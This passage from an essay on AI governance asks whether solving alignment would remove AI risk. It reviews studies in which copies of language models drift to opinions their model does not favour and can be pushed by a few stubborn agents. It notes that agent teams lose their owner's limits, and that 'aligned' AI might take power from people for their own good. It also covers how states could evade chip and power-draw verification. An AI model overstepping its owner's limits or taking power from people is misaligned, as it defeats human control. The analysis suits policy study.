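P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A. Suppose β = 2 and the leaning is slight, with h = 0.1. In an evenly divided group, the copy chooses A 60% of the time. If 95% of the group holds B, it chooses A only 4% of the time, so the group stays at B although every member leans towards A. With the same β, a leaning above about 0.27 would bring the group back to A.

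When copies of Google's model Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided, they favoured gender self-identification over biological sex classification. When 90% of them started with the opposite view, virtually every run ended with that view. But the copies always ended up favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever view they started with. Gemma could get stuck on the side it did not favour in more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

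De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their minds, then removed them. On the gender question, adding 35 of these agents to 50 ordinary copies permanently changed the group's opinion, while on energy even 225 had no lasting effect. They warn that a small number of hostile agents could shift a population's opinion this way, but 35 is not a small number relative to 50.

"Aligned" has an unusual meaning in that study, which counts a group as misaligned if it settles on the opinion its model does not favour by default. Neither opinion has to be harmful, and the default may not be what the developer intended. Großmann uses both experiments to argue that alignment is not sufficient, but acknowledges that neither shows the members were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments are good evidence that present safety training does not reliably carry over to groups,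 but weak evidence about what groups would do after researchers had solved alignment.

A technical discovery could probably prevent the failures that Shen and colleagues saw inside a single organisation. If every agent kept track of the owner's limits, whatever its job, the team would no longer lose them when it divided the work. Opus 4.5 already came close to this in two settings. For harm inside one organisation, the technical verdict is "defeated" if owners want those limits and the method works for whole teams. Where competition between organisations drives Critch's process, the technical verdict is "survives", because every team may be doing exactly what its owner asked. A political discovery defeats that version of the argument if it binds all the participants at once, but only weakens it if someone outside the rule can take over the work of those inside.

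### Aligned to whom

All these verdicts depend on defining alignment as obedience to an owner. If alignment instead means serving humanity's interests, solving it removes most of the danger by definition, much as it does under the definition in ARCHES.

The wider definition doesn't make the problem any easier. Even if a new method could give any system any goal, which would solve alignment in the narrow sense, people would still have to agree on what humanity's interests are. Every owner would then have to accept a system that may refuse their orders for other people's sake, and a would-be dictator would have no reason to buy one. Most of this remaining work is political, so a technical discovery is unlikely to finish it.

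AI systems that served humanity's interests might still take power away from people if they judged that people would be healthier and happier without it. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on whether self-government counts as one of those interests.

Owners are often institutions, which fit neither reading well. An AI system that runs a ministry could obey the president personally. That would turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship, and many officials and citizens would resist. Having the system serve the state as an institution also carries a risk, though it sounds safer. Ministers who approve whatever it proposes may find after some years that they can no longer judge the proposals and that no particular person is giving the orders.

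## Whether new institutions could defeat these arguments

A rule that bound every serious developer in every country would defeat the argument from competition, and similar rules would weaken or defeat most of the others. The common objection that states will never agree to such rules is a forecast based mainly on the fact that they have not agreed so far, just as the forecast that nobody will ever solve alignment is based mainly on the fact that nobody has. People who argue from incentives often rely on the first forecast without noticing. They may be right about what governments and companies gain by racing today, but they assume that nobody will change those incentives.

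Forecasts of this kind have failed before. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now, partly because governments heeded such warnings. Frightening events can also change what governments want. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as a threat that led even the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate relatively quickly.

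Political solutions have two weaknesses that alignment methods lack. They need the consent of governments, including some that expect to win a race and would lose by stopping. They can also collapse in any year, whereas an alignment method remains known once discovered, though developers could stop using it. If the chance of collapse were 2% a year, an agreement would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting fifty. An agreement that only has to last until researchers solve alignment is therefore much easier to achieve than a permanent one, but it would expire just as misuse and obedient AI became the main dangers.

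### How the Montreal Protocol changed incentives

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. They destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. The OECD explains that they do the same damage wherever they escape, so each country has reason to leave the cost of stopping to others. Even so, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it came into force on 1 January 1989. World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade, and 163 countries had ratified the treaty by 1997.

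The Montreal Protocol required members to ban trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and it threatened a ban on products made with them. Each new member therefore gave the remaining countries more reason to join. Suppose a country saves 4 by staying outside and using CFCs, but loses 10 times the members' share of world trade. It does better by joining once members have more than 40% of world trade. If a cheap substitute cuts the saving from 4 to 1, that threshold falls to 10%.

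Substitutes also changed what producers wanted. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont, the world's dominant CFC producer, helped bring about the treaty partly out of self-interest, because CFCs were becoming less profitable and an international rule offered it a market for more profitable alternatives. They also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation.

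In AI, the closest equivalent to a cheap substitute would be an alignment method with a low alignment tax. Governments could require it without asking developers to give up much, so a technical discovery could make political agreement easier. Members of an AI agreement could also refuse to sell chips or rent computing power to countries outside it.

However, agreement would be harder to reach on AI than on CFCs. A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol kept a cheap coolant, while a country outside an AI agreement might hope for a lasting military lead, so the penalty for staying out would have to be far greater. Cheating would also be harder to detect. When factories in eastern China illegally made a banned CFC in the 2010s, scientists detected the extra gas in the atmosphere, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. A secret training run releases nothing that distant instruments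 could measure in the same way.

### What nuclear inspectors could and could not do

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stayed in civilian use. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union each to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases.

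Several states acquired the weapons anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the 1970 treaty. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, while Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq stayed in the treaty and let inspectors visit its declared sites, but ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

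These cases suggest that inspection can help hold states to their promises, but cannot bind states that refuse to join or decide to leave. They also suggest that an AI agreement would be most vulnerable at undeclared sites. Such an agreement may need a lower failure rate than the nuclear one achieved. The world has so far survived four additional nuclear powers, but it might not survive one additional AI developer that lost control of its system or used it to dominate everyone else.

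### Counting chips and finding data centres

Most proposals for a verifiable AI agreement focus on chips, since training a leading model takes thousands of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, finding hidden existing ones, and making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the memory they need. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

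Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Such a limit may be too high. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. If each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that, sites of different sizes would reach the limit as follows:

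| H100 chips | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A cooling plant unusually large for the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days |

A state could therefore break this limit within a month at a site that satellites would probably miss. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried. Whistleblowers and spies might still find them.

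The draft treaty would allow declared data centres to run existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish this from training. It proposes limiting how fast chips can exchange data, because large training runs need fast connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could split a run between several small data centres or blur the difference between training and ordinary use.

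Inspectors could also measure electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a data centre could hide from inspectors who had only its power readings. With Nvidia's A100 chips, the readings in the worst case left room for hidden work equal to 116% of the declared capacity, and one deceptive schedule hid at least 41%. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a group of chips and the outside world, but does not cover undeclared chips.

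Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check whether states are complying with an AI agreement. Three are technical: security features built into chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress, while the checks that rely on people need less preparation. If states made an agreement today, these checks could probably expose a violation on the scale of the largest AI projects but not rule out smaller ones. The agreement would weaken the argument from competition but not defeat it.

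### How long a pause could last

Detecting a violation helps only if other countries still have time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that have both paused AI development. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly resumes gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if its rival catches it in time, the race restarts and it gets 1.0. With a probability q of being caught, cheating does not pay if

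q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires q to be at least 32%. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of catching a government to deter it, provided it weighs the odds. But if q is 32%, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

If inspectors make an average of m discoveries a month and the rival has w months to respond, then

q = 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ

A shorter response time therefore requires more monitoring. In the example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. But companies keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme could move faster later on. The response time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs each country more than it gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still well short of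 the five-year pause in the proposal Gan examines.

The payoffs are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also leaves out a risk that Gan takes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. On the other hand, the response time shrinks because the number of chips keeps growing, so an agreement that also limited chip production should last longer.

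The risk also depends on what happens after the pause. In Gan's simulation, a two-year pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when the first country completes its system, but a 79% chance if the other country then completes its own.

### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but the steps below do not limit how fast either country develops it. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News reported, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After a second meeting in November, the US treasury secretary said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions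 should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

American state laws mainly require disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes three of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it also requires annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a US state in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

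None of these laws makes it less profitable to be first. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. Disclosure could still change incentives if customers or courts punish companies for what they reveal.

A federal rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 slows China in the race but gives American developers no reason to slow down. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. In Gan's model, slowing the country that is behind gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, which would make an agreement easier to police. But the rule may also make China less willing to sign one.

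The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would change American developers' incentives much more. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (*Reason*, 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. Even if it became law, it could not by itself stop developers abroad.

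Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm. They accept that no legal framework for this exists yet. Until somebody can enforce the duty, it will do little to change what governments gain by racing.

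### Institutions that are too strong

An institution able to stop every dangerous developer might also be able to suppress every political opponent. Bostrom's proposals for stronger policing raise this worry most acutely, but checks on AI chips could also lead toward that kind of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. As training becomes more efficient, inspectors will have to watch smaller sites, and eventually perhaps ordinary offices and home computers. Governments could delay this by banning research into more efficient training, but then they would have to monitor what researchers study and publish.

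In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an internationally agreed halt to the most advanced AI development. They rate its risks of war, misuse and loss of control as low, but its risk of "bad lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium. They rate the lock-in risk of the alternative, an American national project to control AI worldwide, as high. Barnett and Scher support a halt, but they are right to compare its lock-in risk with that of the alternative, because a world without an agreement could also end in tyranny. If permanent tyranny and an AI catastrophe were equally bad, an agreement that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 3% would be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of tyranny by less than seven percentage points.

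The design of the institution could reduce the danger. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring only large-scale computing, protecting companies' confidential information, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The START inspections show that rivals can check on each other without a common ruler. But dividing power also makes it easier for a determined state to hold out, as North Korea did. Nobody has yet shown how to avoid both problems, though this doesn't prove that it can't be done.

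### Whether research could settle what remains

Some supporters of a pause argue that research alone will not settle the problems that would remain even if alignment were solved. These include misuse, the gradual loss of human influence, the treatment of AI systems whose welfare might matter, and moral errors that powerful AI could make permanent. They point out that philosophers have made little progress on comparable problems in 300 years, so ten more years of research are unlikely to solve all of these. If there were five such problems, each with an independent 50% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all five would be about 3%. They conclude that gaining time matters more than working on each problem directly.

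One reply is that aligned AI could do the research. If people can solve these problems at all, AI as capable as people should be able to solve them too, and probably faster. Success on one problem would then make success on the others more likely, so multiplying the separate chances would understate the chance of solving them all. The slow progress of the past 300 years is a trend that may not continue, since it came from human researchers without such help.

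This reply works best for problems that somebody can recognise as solved. It is hard to train AI to give good answers in philosophy when people disagree about which answers are good, and AI may become able to speed up its own development before anyone manages to do so. People also have to act on a correct answer. Moral philosophers widely agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. Research by people or AI also cannot settle a conflict over who should control AI systems and share in what they produce, because the two sides may agree on all the facts and still want different things. They would then need a bargain that both have reason to keep.
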